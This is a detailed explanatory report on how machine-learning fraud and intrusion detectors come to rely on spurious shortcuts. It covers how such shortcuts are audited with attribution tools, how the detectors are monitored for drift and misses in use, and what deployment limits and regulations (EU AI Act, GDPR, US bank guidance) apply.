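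An attribution may also make no sense without the training data. The botnet classifier missed one malicious connection mainly because the connection used port 3389. In the training data, mostly harmless computers had used this port, so the classifier had learned to treat it as a sign of harmless traffic. Someone who hadn't seen that data would expect the port to raise suspicion, because it belongs to remote-desktop software that attackers often target.

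### Explanations based on impossible traffic

SHAP and LIME calculate what a feature adds by querying the model with artificial cases. Some of these cases are impossible, such as a connection whose longest packet is shorter than its average packet. Two detectors that agree on all possible traffic could therefore get different explanations because they treat impossible traffic differently. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) proved that two such detectors get the same explanation if the method queries only cases that obey the rules of network traffic.

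They then adapted four attribution methods to respect more of these rules, and compared the adapted and standard versions on three types of supervised classifier and four intrusion datasets. In six of the 12 combinations, standard LIME produced the same top features every time it was run on the same case. In those six, the adapted version's lists had an average overlap of only 0.575 between runs, where 1 means identical lists. Consistent results from standard LIME are therefore weak evidence that it has found the right features. However, the adapted version draws its artificial cases differently, so some of the extra variation may come from the sampling.

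El-Mahmoud and colleagues also replaced the top features with their average values and checked whether larger attributions went with larger changes in the score. The correlation changed sign in five of the 12 combinations. For the neural network, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07, so the adapted version looked worse. But using average values can also create impossible traffic, so it is hard to know which result to trust.

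Rankings from the adapted methods agreed with each other more than rankings from the standard methods did, with an average correlation of 0.366 versus 0.217. Both correlations are low, and two of the adapted methods use the same reference case, which probably increases their agreement. The experiments did not include planted shortcuts, so they don't show that an auditor would find more shortcuts with the adapted methods.

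### Trustee: copying a detector with a small tree

SHAP and LIME explain one case at a time, whereas Trustee, the tool Jacobs and colleagues developed and used to examine nPrintML and Kitsune, approximates a whole model with a small decision tree. It builds the tree as follows, with the starting settings they suggest.

1. Run the model on its training data and record its verdicts.
2. Draw a random 30% of these cases and train a decision tree on part of them to predict the model's verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are correct.
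3. Test the tree on the rest of the sample. Add the cases it gets wrong to the data again, with the model's verdicts, so that later trees see them more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 50 trees, and keep the one with the highest fidelity, meaning the closest agreement with the model.
5. Prune this tree to the 10 branches that decide the most cases.
6. Repeat the whole process 10 times and choose the pruned tree that agrees most often with the others.

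Step 6 guards against an unlucky sample. In 50 single runs on the classifier that recognised Heartbleed, most trees agreed closely, but a few had an average agreement of only about 80%.

The procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for anomaly detectors. For Kitsune, a tree with three branches accounted for 94% of the variation in the anomaly scores. An expert still has to judge whether the features in the tree make sense, and Jacobs and colleagues stress that finding nothing suspicious does not make a model trustworthy.

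### The VPN classifier

The clearest example of both Trustee's value and its limits is a neural network that recognises traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs). VPNs send a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel. The neural network reads the first 784 bytes of each session as the pixels of a 28-by-28 image. Its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9% for both VPN and ordinary traffic.

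Trustee produced a tree that used only bytes 43, 47 and 49 and matched all the network's verdicts on the test data. When Jacobs and colleagues looked up what these bytes meant, they found that all the ordinary traffic began with an Ethernet header, which contains the hardware addresses of the sender and receiver. About 90% of the VPN traffic had no such header, so the fields that normally follow it were in different positions.

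The tree relied on three bytes that have nothing to do with VPNs, mainly byte 49. In most VPN sessions, this byte held the code for the transport protocol, either 6 or 17. In ordinary sessions, it was part of the sender's hardware address, which could be any number but was usually above 17. The tree therefore classified a session as VPN traffic if byte 49 was at most 17, and used the other two bytes for exceptions, such as two computers that produced ordinary traffic but had a 2 or a 13 in that position.

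The researchers then changed the three bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble ordinary traffic. The tree predicted that the network would misclassify all of these sessions. The network's accuracy did not change, so they scrambled longer stretches of bytes.

| Altered bytes | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
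| 0 to 63 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

The network had other shortcuts available because the missing header had shifted many more than three bytes. The recording format also indicates whether an Ethernet header follows. In the two sample sessions that the researchers print, byte 23 is 1 for the ordinary session and 101 for the VPN session. The network's performance fell to little better than chance only when they scrambled the first 128 bytes.

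A decision tree trained to copy a model can match its verdicts perfectly without relying on the same features. When many bytes always change together, a tree that uses any of them will give the same verdicts as a model that uses the others. The auditor therefore has to treat the tree's explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features the tree uses and checking that the model's verdicts change as predicted. If they don't, the model may still rely on the same kind of shortcut in other features.

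Some of the fall in accuracy in the scrambling test may not be due to shortcuts. The first 128 bytes include packet lengths and other details that might be legitimate signs of a VPN, and random bytes look unlike any real session. A cleaner test would give both kinds of traffic the same headers and retrain the network.

Another option is to use a readable model from the start. Nadeem and colleagues recommend this and expect the loss of accuracy to be smaller in security than in other fields, but their own experiment gives little support for that expectation. With the two suspect features, a nine-node decision tree was only 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the complex classifier, largely because the shortcuts were simple. Without those features, the readable model's balanced accuracy fell to 58.1%, and the gap grew to 16.3 points.

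### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An auditor who already suspects the Ethernet header knows which bytes to change. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help auditors who don't suspect a particular shortcut. They trained supervised image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and confirmed that reliance with the spurious score. The classifiers estimated age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis and recognised dog breeds.

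Attributions usually highlighted the tag when an image contained it, but they also tended to do so for classifiers that did not rely on it, which could lead an auditor to reject a sound model. The blur was hard to detect with any of the methods, even for someone looking for it.

The researchers also compared explanations of images without the tag. For three of the four attribution methods, the heatmaps from faulty and sound classifiers were only weakly similar, at 0.32 to 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical, so the fault did leave some trace. However, an auditor normally has no sound version of the model for comparison, and a different heatmap does not show that a tag is the cause.

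The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people not warned about a shortcut, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. When the researchers named possible shortcuts in advance, only one kind of explanation lowered the median to 2, a method that measures how strongly the classifier reacts to a concept the user supplies, such as the tag.

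Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been warned. That is fair if the aim is to make people reject the model. However, two of the three kinds of explanation did lead people to rate faulty classifiers lower, though not low enough to reject them, without lowering their ratings of sound ones.

A payment detector with fifteen named features should be easier to audit than an image classifier. An auditor can alter each feature in turn, and even all 105 pairs, without first having to guess which ones the detector uses as a shortcut. Testing every input and pair this way becomes impractical with the 784 bytes of the VPN classifier or the pixels of a product photograph.

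### Test on data from the place of use

Testing a detector on cases from the deployment site can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, unless the shortcut also works there. The campus test of nPrintML exposed one this way, but it required a second detection system to label the traffic.

Comparing the fields themselves is an easier first step. Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same apps on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. They measured how much each field's distribution differed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.06 for packet length but 2.36 for the TCP window size, the amount of data a computer is ready to accept. A detector that relies on the window size may fail on a different network even if the window size is truly linked to the attacks.

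A few local labels can also help repair a model. When Sharma and colleagues moved a classifier from one of their collections to the other, it failed at first, but five labelled examples of each class recovered 91% of the lost performance. Their classes were types of service, for which examples are easy to get, whereas a company may have no examples of most attacks on its own network.

A small local test leaves recall very uncertain. A detector that misses 10% of frauds has about a 4% chance of catching all 30 frauds in a test. The false positive rate is much easier to measure, because almost all local cases are harmless. A few days of ordinary traffic can show whether an anomaly detector flags normal activity just because the new site differs from its training data.

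Local data can't expose a shortcut that still works at that site. For example, a detector that relies on the zero seconds in a payment processor's timestamps would pass an audit on local data until the processor corrected them.

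## What monitoring in use would catch the failure?

A detector that relies on a shortcut can pass an audit and fail later, so the operator also has to monitor it in use. Input monitors compare the fields of new cases with those of older ones. Score monitors do the same with anomaly scores, and attribution monitors track how much each field contributes to the scores. These monitors need no labels, so they can flag a change within hours. Outcome monitors count the frauds or attacks that the detector caught and missed. These counts matter most to the operator, but missed cases may be discovered late or never.

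### A drift statistic

A drift statistic measures how far new data have moved from a reference period. One widely used example comes from credit scoring, where lenders periodically test whether their clients still resemble those on whom they built a scorecard, according to du Pisanie (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The population stability index (PSI) divides a field or score into bins and compares each bin's share of the reference cases, eᵢ, with its share of the new cases, aᵢ:

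PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

The index is zero if the shares are identical, and it equals the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift.

The table applies it to the earlier example of a million payments, in which a software update raised missed frauds from 40 to 260. The shares in the first two rows are invented.

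| Anomaly score | Share before | Share after | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60.0% | 70.0% | 0.0154 |
| Medium | 39.4% | 29.6% | 0.0282 |
| Above the threshold | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0006 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.044 |

This counts as stable on the index. The scores above the threshold matter most, but they contribute about 1% of the total because so few payments have them.

A significance test would immediately flag the fall from 5,955 alerts to 4,237, which is about 17 times larger than the typical chance variation. But with a million payments, almost any change is significant, including one caused by a holiday weekend. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the PSI so that lenders can test it for significance instead of relying on rules of thumb. Such a test controls false alarms due to chance, but real, harmless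 changes can still trigger it.

Sparse bins also cause false alarms. If a merchant category had no payments in the reference month, eᵢ is zero and a single new payment makes the index infinite. According to the same paper, one sparse bin can dominate the sum. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this because it can't exceed ln 2, but it is less sensitive to real shifts.

### Why drift alarms say little about misses

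Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, examined 250 drift alarms raised while supervised classifiers processed benchmark network traffic. For each alarm, they measured how much accuracy the classifier had lost over the previous five batches of traffic, and how much better a retrained one did over the next five. The size of the drift had almost no correlation with the benefit of retraining (between −0.01 and 0.05), while the earlier loss of accuracy had a correlation of about 0.7. Part of that stronger correlation arises because a classifier that has lost accuracy has more room to improve. Measuring the loss also requires labels, and drift monitors are meant to work without them.

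Drift monitors can also miss a serious failure. When the fraud ring in the earlier example bought new phones, the old phone's share of payments fell from 0.20% to 0.08%. That gives a PSI of only about 0.001, although the model that relied on the old phone now missed every fraud. The PSI was low because honest customers still used the old phone, so the distribution of phones hardly changed. The model failed because the link between phone and fraud changed, and no statistic computed from unlabelled inputs measures that link.

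New classes of data can be hard to detect even when they are far more common than fraud. In *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026), drift detectors had more trouble with newly appearing classes than with general drift, even though each new class made up 10 to 30% of a batch. In the example of a million payments, frauds make up 0.1%.

Monitoring each field separately shows the operator which fields have drifted. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) uses this approach to find network features that stay stable over time. The paper notes that a feature with a constant value is perfectly stable but useless for detection. A shortcut can be just as stable, so a lack of drift alerts is not evidence that a detector relies on the right features.

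### A shift test for anomaly detectors

Most work on drift concerns supervised classifiers. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents OWAD, a method that monitors the scores of detectors trained only on normal cases.

1. Convert each score into the share of known normal cases that look less normal. A value of 0.8 means that the case looks more normal than 80% of them. Raw scores often bunch together, which hides changes.
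2. Sort the converted scores of old and new cases into two histograms and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.
3. Mix the old and new cases, split them at random and recompute the divergence, many times over. If random splits rarely give a divergence as large as the real one, report a shift.
4. Choose a small set of cases, as many of them old as possible, that reproduces the new distribution. An analyst checks the new ones and removes any real anomalies.
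5. Retrain the detector on this set, with a penalty for changing the parameters that matter most for old cases that are still typical.

The researchers tried this for 18 weeks on logs from a Chinese power-grid company. The table gives the number of false alarms for three devices.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, not updated | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update |
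| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The causes were harmless. Device B had a very different number of users and different use of a file-transfer service, and a system update had changed the order in which device C started its services. The test detected both shifts, but it ran only every nine weeks, so a change just after one test could have caused false alarms for two months. It detected no shift on device A, where false alarms had risen more than fivefold.

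Han and colleagues could not count missed anomalies in this trial because nobody knew the true ones, but they could in an experiment with labelled logs from a supercomputer. In the first period after the shift, their method reduced false alarms from 2,404 to 1,491 and misses from 135 to 120. A rival method they had adapted from supervised learning reduced false alarms to 1,508 but raised misses to 552. An operator who counted only false alarms would have seen almost no difference between the two methods.

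### What has followed

Labelling by the analyst takes the most work in this method. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) replaces the analyst's labels with ones the detector generates itself, and reports F1 scores up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's. This detector is trained on labelled attacks as well as normal traffic.

In one of the two tests, the detector was trained on CICIDS2017 and evaluated on a balanced 2019 dataset, in which about 98% of the normal traffic was synthetic. The inputs included addresses, flow identifiers and timestamps, so the detector could have relied on the shortcuts that audits had found in such data. Automatic labelling can also mark a missed attack as normal traffic and add it to the training data.

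Several methods from 2026 also adapt detectors to new data, but the evidence again comes from benchmarks. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) covers 15 tabular datasets, one of which has only nine anomalies. Its method flags every case above a fixed percentile of the new scores, so the number of alerts can't reveal a failure. *ACORN-IDS* (2026) and *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection* (2026) update intrusion detectors as traffic arrives. The latter's test for changes was so slow that the researchers used only 5,000 training rows per task on one dataset.

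Adaptation worked less well on an industrial testbed. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), recalibrating a 2015 model with data from 2017 did not restore its performance. The paper recommends retraining, but a model trained on the 2017 data failed again on data from 2019. The paper's threshold fixes the expected false positive rate, so a gradual rise above that rate is a sign of trouble. An operator who monitors this rate should also set a lower limit for it, because an update that lowers all scores makes the rate fall.

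### Watching attributions

Attribution monitors aren't affected by changes in fields that the detector doesn't use, and they can detect changes that cancel out in the score. For example, if an update adds 5 points to the typical contribution of a payment's amount and removes 5 from that of its hour, the attributions change even though the scores stay the same.

*Explanation Shift* (2022) found that comparing old and new Shapley values on tabular data could outperform measures of change in the inputs or predictions, and suggested the comparison as an indicator of declining performance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) took up the same idea but concluded that the method can't detect a change in the link between inputs and labels, or predict how much performance will fall.

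An attribution monitor would therefore catch only some broken shortcuts. If a payment processor stopped setting the seconds in its timestamps to zero, a detector that relied on the zeros would suddenly get much less of its score from that field. If thieves moved to another processor instead, honest payments would still have the zeros, so the average attribution would barely change.

*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) describes a way to trace a loss of performance back to the shifted features that caused it. The method tests its result by shifting those features back and checking whether performance recovers. It is more useful for finding the cause of a known failure than for noticing one.

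### Waiting for outcomes

*Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026), a paper from Mastercard, uses illustrative figures, not measurements, to show how few frauds end up with a correct label. Of 10,000 frauds, the bank declines 4,000 and never learns whether it was right. Another 2,000 are never reported, 1,500 are reported too late for training, and about 200 are labeled wrongly. That leaves about 2,300 with correct labels in time for training.

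Outcomes can still give an early warning if the bank compares payments of the same age. Dhama's example of an ordinary card network assumes that people report 70% of frauds and that half of the reports arrive within about 23 days. If all the payments in the one-million example took place on one day, the bank would receive about 5 reports of missed frauds in the following week if that day was before the update, and about 34 if it was after. More fraud could also explain the rise, but then the detector should have caught more frauds too. The number it caught fell from 960 to 740, so the detector is the more likely cause.

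This works less well where victims have little reason to report. For instant bank transfers, Dhama assumes only 20% of frauds get reported and half of those reports take more than 139 days. Dhama also warns that criminals can target the types of payment whose labels arrive slowest.

### Random checks

An operator who can't wait can look for misses directly. In the example, a random check of 10,000 unflagged payments would find an average of 0.4 missed frauds before the update and 2.6 after it. If the bank raised an alarm only when it found at least three, it would notice the failure about half the time. A check of 40,000 payments would find an average of 1.6 before the update and 10.4 after it, which is enough to tell the two apart, but it would take more than 6,600 hours at ten minutes per payment.

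The reviewers would also have to make almost no mistakes. *Virtual Control Group* (2022), a paper on measuring the performance of financial risk systems, describes manual fraud labels as extremely noisy. If reviewers mistook one harmless payment in a thousand for fraud, a check of 10,000 payments would produce about 10 false discoveries, far more than the 2.6 real ones.

Reviewers can find attacks faster by starting with cases that look suspicious for some other reason. In simulations by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, finding an attack by inspecting random flows took five to eight times as much effort as searching among alerts. Such a search can't show how common misses are, because the cases aren't a random sample. The researchers kept a separate random sample for judging their models.

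### Seeded tests

A seeded test sends a known, harmless imitation of a fraud or attack through the live detector. If the imitations are as hard to detect as real frauds, the detector would miss about 8 out of 200 before the update and 52 after it. With only 50 imitations, it would miss about 2 before and 13 after. A bank could run that many every day, and nobody would have to search for the missed frauds because the bank already knows which transactions are imitations.

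Seeded tests cover only the frauds or attacks that someone thought to imitate. They can also contain the shortcut. If the bank copied its test payments from the ring's old frauds, they would all appear to come from the old phone, and the detector would keep flagging them while it missed every fraud from the new phones. Each feature suspected of being a shortcut should therefore be absent from some of the tests.

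The imitations also have to enter the system where real payments do, since a test that starts after the data processing would miss a fault in the processing. The bank then has to keep them out of its training data and its statistics on customers and terminals. Many existing test tools don't show whether the live model would recognise a risky payment. The payment company Stripe, for example, offers card numbers that produce a preset risk level in an isolated test environment, so that a shop can check whether its software responds properly.

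There seems to be little published evidence on how well seeded tests work for live anomaly detectors.

### A second detector

A second detector can find frauds that nobody thought to imitate. Suppose it catches 600 of the 1,000 frauds in the example, and its misses are unrelated to the main detector's. It would catch 24 frauds that the main detector missed before the update, and 156 afterwards. Once investigators had checked its alerts, this increase would be a clear sign of trouble.

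The overlap even gives an estimate of the total number of frauds, in the same way that ecologists estimate an animal population by catching it twice:

total ≈ (caught by the first × caught by the second) / caught by both.

After the update, this gives an estimate of 740 × 600 / 444 = 1,000 frauds, so the bank could infer the 260 misses without finding them all. The estimate is too low if the detectors tend to miss the same frauds. If both detectors caught 560 of the same frauds, the estimate would be about 793, and the main detector would seem to have missed only 53.

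The second detector should therefore work differently from the first and, if possible, receive its data by another route. *UNAD+* (2026) builds on an intrusion detector that combines 50 models of each of two types, all trained on harmless traffic. One type compares the density of data around a case with the density around its neighbours. The other measures how easily random splits of the data separate a case from the rest. The models vote on each case, which may improve the verdict, but a monitor would also need to record their disagreements. There seem to be no published accounts of banks or security teams using such disagreements to monitor their detectors.

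### Letting some suspicious payments through

Some payment companies describe monitoring in which they let through a small random share of the payments they would otherwise block, to get labels for them.

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's talk about Stripe's fraud system, explains the method with made-up numbers. The system scores a million payments and would normally block 100,000, but it lets a random 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each represents 20 flagged frauds, so the system flagged about 80,000 in total. Another 10,000 frauds scored too low to be blocked, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

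The labels also help with retraining. Stripe once retrained a model after a year, with the same features and the same amount of data, and the new model did much worse. Manapat attributes this to the old model, which had blocked many frauds and so kept them out of the new training data. An announcement of a Stripe talk at the PyData conference describes the same problem, in which new models "forget" how to detect the frauds that earlier ones blocked.

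If the bank in the one-million example normally blocked every flagged payment, letting 5% of them through after the update would admit about 37 frauds. From these, the bank would estimate that it had flagged 740 frauds, give or take about 120. The bank could lose less money by letting through many payments just above the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and very few with the highest scores. It would then weight each payment it let through by one divided by that payment's chance of getting through. Manapat suggests treating the losses as a monthly budget for evaluation, and allows about 60 days for disputes to arrive.

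Other companies have described similar schemes. A Visa patent by Bayer, Brocoum and Li (2014), in *Software and methods for risk and fraud mitigation*, covers processing randomly chosen payments without the active fraud rules to measure how well those rules work. Adyen, another payment company, settles a very small random share of all payments regardless of their risk score. None of these descriptions includes a case where the method exposed a shortcut. According to *Virtual Control Group*, regulation or product design often rules out the method.

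Letting blocked payments through also reveals nothing new about payments the detector never flagged. The recall estimate still depends on victims to report those.

### Re-testing after every change

An operator can catch some failures without statistics by storing a few thousand raw cases, with their customer histories, and running them through the whole system every day. Each case should get the same score as before if the software hasn't changed, so any difference reveals a change, even an unannounced one. In the image-resizing experiment, replaying the original photographs would have shown the fall in scores before the detector missed any new defects.

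A replay can't detect changes outside the system. If a payment processor corrected its timestamps, the stored payments would still have the old ones, so the operator would need an input monitor to notice the change. Han and colleagues recommend testing for shifts at regular intervals and after events such as system updates.

Updates meant to repair a detector also need testing. In one set of experiments by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, 39% of automatic updates made an intrusion classifier worse. The new versions were trained on less data than the old ones and had to reuse the old feature scaling. When each new version had its own scaling and as much data as the old one, updates no longer did harm on average. In each of 13 replays of recorded traffic in its original order, always updating did at least as well overall as never updating.

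The table matches each kind of failure to the monitors most likely to catch it. The delays are rough estimates for a monitor that is already running.

| Failure | Monitor most likely to catch it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| A change in the operator's own software alters the scores | Replay of stored cases, or seeded tests | None if run before release, otherwise about a day |
| A supplier changes a field that serves as a shortcut | Input or attribution monitor for that field | Days |
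| Harmless activity changes and false alarms rise | Alert counts, or a shift test on the scores | Days, or until the next scheduled test |
| Thieves stop showing the shortcut | Seeded tests without the shortcut, a second detector, or disputed payments | Days for the first two, weeks for disputes |
| Blocked frauds disappear from the training labels | Random share of payments let through | About two months |
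| A new kind of attack appears that nobody imitated | Second detector, or victims' reports | Days to months |
| A quiet attack escapes both detectors and no victim reports it | Very large random checks | Months, or never |

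## What limits on deployment are reasonable or required?

Audits and monitoring take time, and the operator has to decide what the detector may do in the meantime. The table lists four stages that give the detector increasing power. The evidence column is a suggestion based on the audits and monitors described earlier, not an official standard.

| Stage | What happens to a flagged case | Evidence to have first |
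|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Nothing, because the system only records the score | The detector beats a trivial baseline on a suitable split of the data |
| Advice | A person decides what to do | The false positive rate on local cases, and scores that stay stable when irrelevant fields change |
| Reversible action | The system asks for a second proof of identity, delays a payment or isolates a laptop | Recall on seeded tests that lack the suspected shortcuts, and a known time for undoing mistakes |
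| Automatic blocking | The system refuses the payment, closes the account or cuts off a server | Precision at the blocking threshold, a random share of cases let through, and a replay test after every update |

During a silent trial, nobody acts on the detector's scores, so the detector can't influence which frauds investigators confirm, as it can in later stages. The trial reveals false alarms much sooner than misses. If 3,000 harmless payments produce no false alarm, the bank can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. A large bank processes that many payments in minutes. Measuring recall takes about two months because cardholders need time to dispute the frauds.

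How easily an action can be reversed depends on whom it affects. A second identity check takes most customers a few seconds, but someone who has lost their phone may be unable to pay at all. Isolating an office laptop is a nuisance, but a hospital's server could be dangerous to isolate even for ten minutes.

### Where a human reviewer adds little

A reviewer helps most by finding information that the detector lacks. An investigator can phone the cardholder and quickly learn whether a payment was genuine, but an analyst who reads the same flow record as the detector can add much less. In tests by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts often failed to find the cause of an alarm.

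Reviewers who see only flagged cases can't find missed frauds. Human review is also too slow when the system must answer within milliseconds, as at a card terminal. Some reviewers may simply follow the score. An operator can test for this by mixing in harmless cases with artificially high scores and counting how many the reviewers clear.

### The case for narrow use

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), asked why so few network operators used machine-learning detectors after years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to past examples than at finding something new. Errors are also unusually harmful in intrusion detection. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.

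"Outside the Closed World", a 2010 paper on machine learning for network intrusion detection, recommends starting from a defined threat, including how much harm a missed attack would do and how skilled the attackers are. It recommends detectors with a narrow scope, aimed at a particular kind of activity. It also asks researchers to find out why a detector gives its results, and to examine its correct verdicts as well as its errors.

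A narrow scope makes shortcuts easier to recognise. If a detector is meant to detect only data smuggled out through name lookups, the number and length of the lookups should affect the score and the time-to-live value should not. With a detector for "anything unusual", nobody can say in advance which features are irrelevant.

But a narrow scope is not enough. The classifier that recognised Heartbleed had a precisely defined target and still failed when the attacker closed each connection promptly. Understanding what the classifier responded to would have exposed that weakness. Narrow use also makes an anomaly detector less able to catch new kinds of fraud and attack.

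### The case for wider use

Dorothy Denning made an early case for broad anomaly detection in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She argued that most computer systems have security flaws, that finding and fixing all of them is not feasible, and that even a very secure system is vulnerable to insiders who abuse their access. On this view, a detector adds a layer of defence and can be useful even if it is not reliable enough to stand alone.

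Restrictions can also cause harm. At Target, automatic deletion of malicious files might have limited the theft of card data, but staff had switched it off.

American bank regulators accept a version of the argument from delay. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks generally validate a model before its first use, but an urgent business need may justify using it earlier. In that case, the guidance suggests controls such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This is a compromise between the two positions, since the bank gets some benefit from the model before validating it.

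### A comparison of costs

We can test both arguments on the earlier example of a million payments, in which a software update cut the number of frauds caught from 960 to 740 and the number of false alarms from 4,995 to 3,497. Suppose catching a fraud saves the bank 100 euros. A false alarm costs 5 euros if an investigator checks it, and 25 euros if the system blocks an honest customer.

| Detector | Net benefit as advice | Net benefit with automatic blocking |
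|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €0 |
| Before the update | €71,025 | −€28,875 |
| After the update | €56,515 | −€13,425 |

Even the faulty detector is far better than none when it is used only for advice. Both versions do more harm than good when they block payments automatically, although a higher threshold that blocked only the most suspicious payments might still be worthwhile. These calculations count harm to honest customers only when it costs the bank money.

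A flawed detector can be worse than having none. After the fraud ring bought new phones, the model that relied on the ring's old phones was worse than no detector, whatever costs are assumed.

The argument about layers depends on the bank keeping the other layers. Suppose its older handwritten rules catch half of all frauds, independently of the detector, and add 1,000 false alarms, which cost 5,000 euros to investigate. Before the update, the rules catch only 20 frauds that the detector misses, worth 2,000 euros. They cost more than they save, so a manager might reasonably delete them. After the update, they would catch 130 such frauds, worth 13,000 euros. An inflated test result for the detector can therefore lead a bank to remove protection it will need when the shortcut fails.

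Delaying deployment also costs money. If a bank has only rules, adding the working detector in an advisory role is worth about 23,000 euros per million payments, so a bank that processes a million payments a day would lose about 1.4 million euros during a 60-day silent trial. That is a good reason to keep the trial short and move to advisory use once the false positive rate is known, but it doesn't justify going straight to automatic blocking.

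### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for certain biases and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so these duties will not normally apply to a bank's fraud detector.

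The European Commission explains the exception in its non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The system's main purpose must be fraud detection, as when a bank uses it mainly to detect anomalies and not to judge whether someone will repay a loan. The system remains exempt even if a lender later uses its output in a credit assessment, so a shortcut in an exempt fraud detector could affect who gets a loan.

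The exception does not cover anti-money-laundering systems, but point 5(b) applies to them only if they are also used to assess creditworthiness. Life and health insurers have no fraud exception for systems that set prices or assess applicants' risk. A separate system that only checks claims is outside that category.

Welfare authorities face stricter treatment. Under the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even when a case handler takes over afterwards. This classification would cover a tool like Amsterdam's Smart Check.

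Most intrusion detectors also fall outside the high-risk category. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Commission excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity, including those that help detect unauthorised access. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in an electricity grid's data to monitor functions such as stability. The same type of model could therefore be high-risk when used to detect grid faults but exempt when used only to detect hackers.

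None of the duties for high-risk systems applied at the end of 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

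Technical standards are late as well. According to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. Developers still lack most of the agreed methods for showing compliance.

### Automated decisions under data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

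Closing a customer's account would probably count as a significant effect. Refusing a single card payment is a less clear case.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily take a system outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that staff nearly always follow.

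Article 22 of the GDPR protects people whom a system treats badly, so it concerns false alarms far more than misses. A customer who contests a decision might expose a shortcut that the detector relies on, but the article doesn't require the bank to search for one. A separate proposal to amend the regulation was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

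### US guidance for banks

From 2011, the main American guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter that asked banks to validate their models, monitor them and compare their outputs with real outcomes. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2, which also replaced a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

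The new guidance recommends several practices that could reveal a shortcut. Developers may test a model on data from a later period, and validators may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. Banks should also monitor whether changes in products, clients or markets have made a model less reliable. These recommendations also apply to models bought from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

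The model risk guidance is advisory, however. The Federal Reserve states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It also defines model risk in terms of financial consequences, so it gives banks more reason to worry about fraud losses than about honest customers they wrongly block.

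The guidance covers only part of a typical fraud system. It applies to an autoencoder that scores payments, but not to simple handwritten rules or to a generative AI agent that reviews the alerts. The regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside the guidance.

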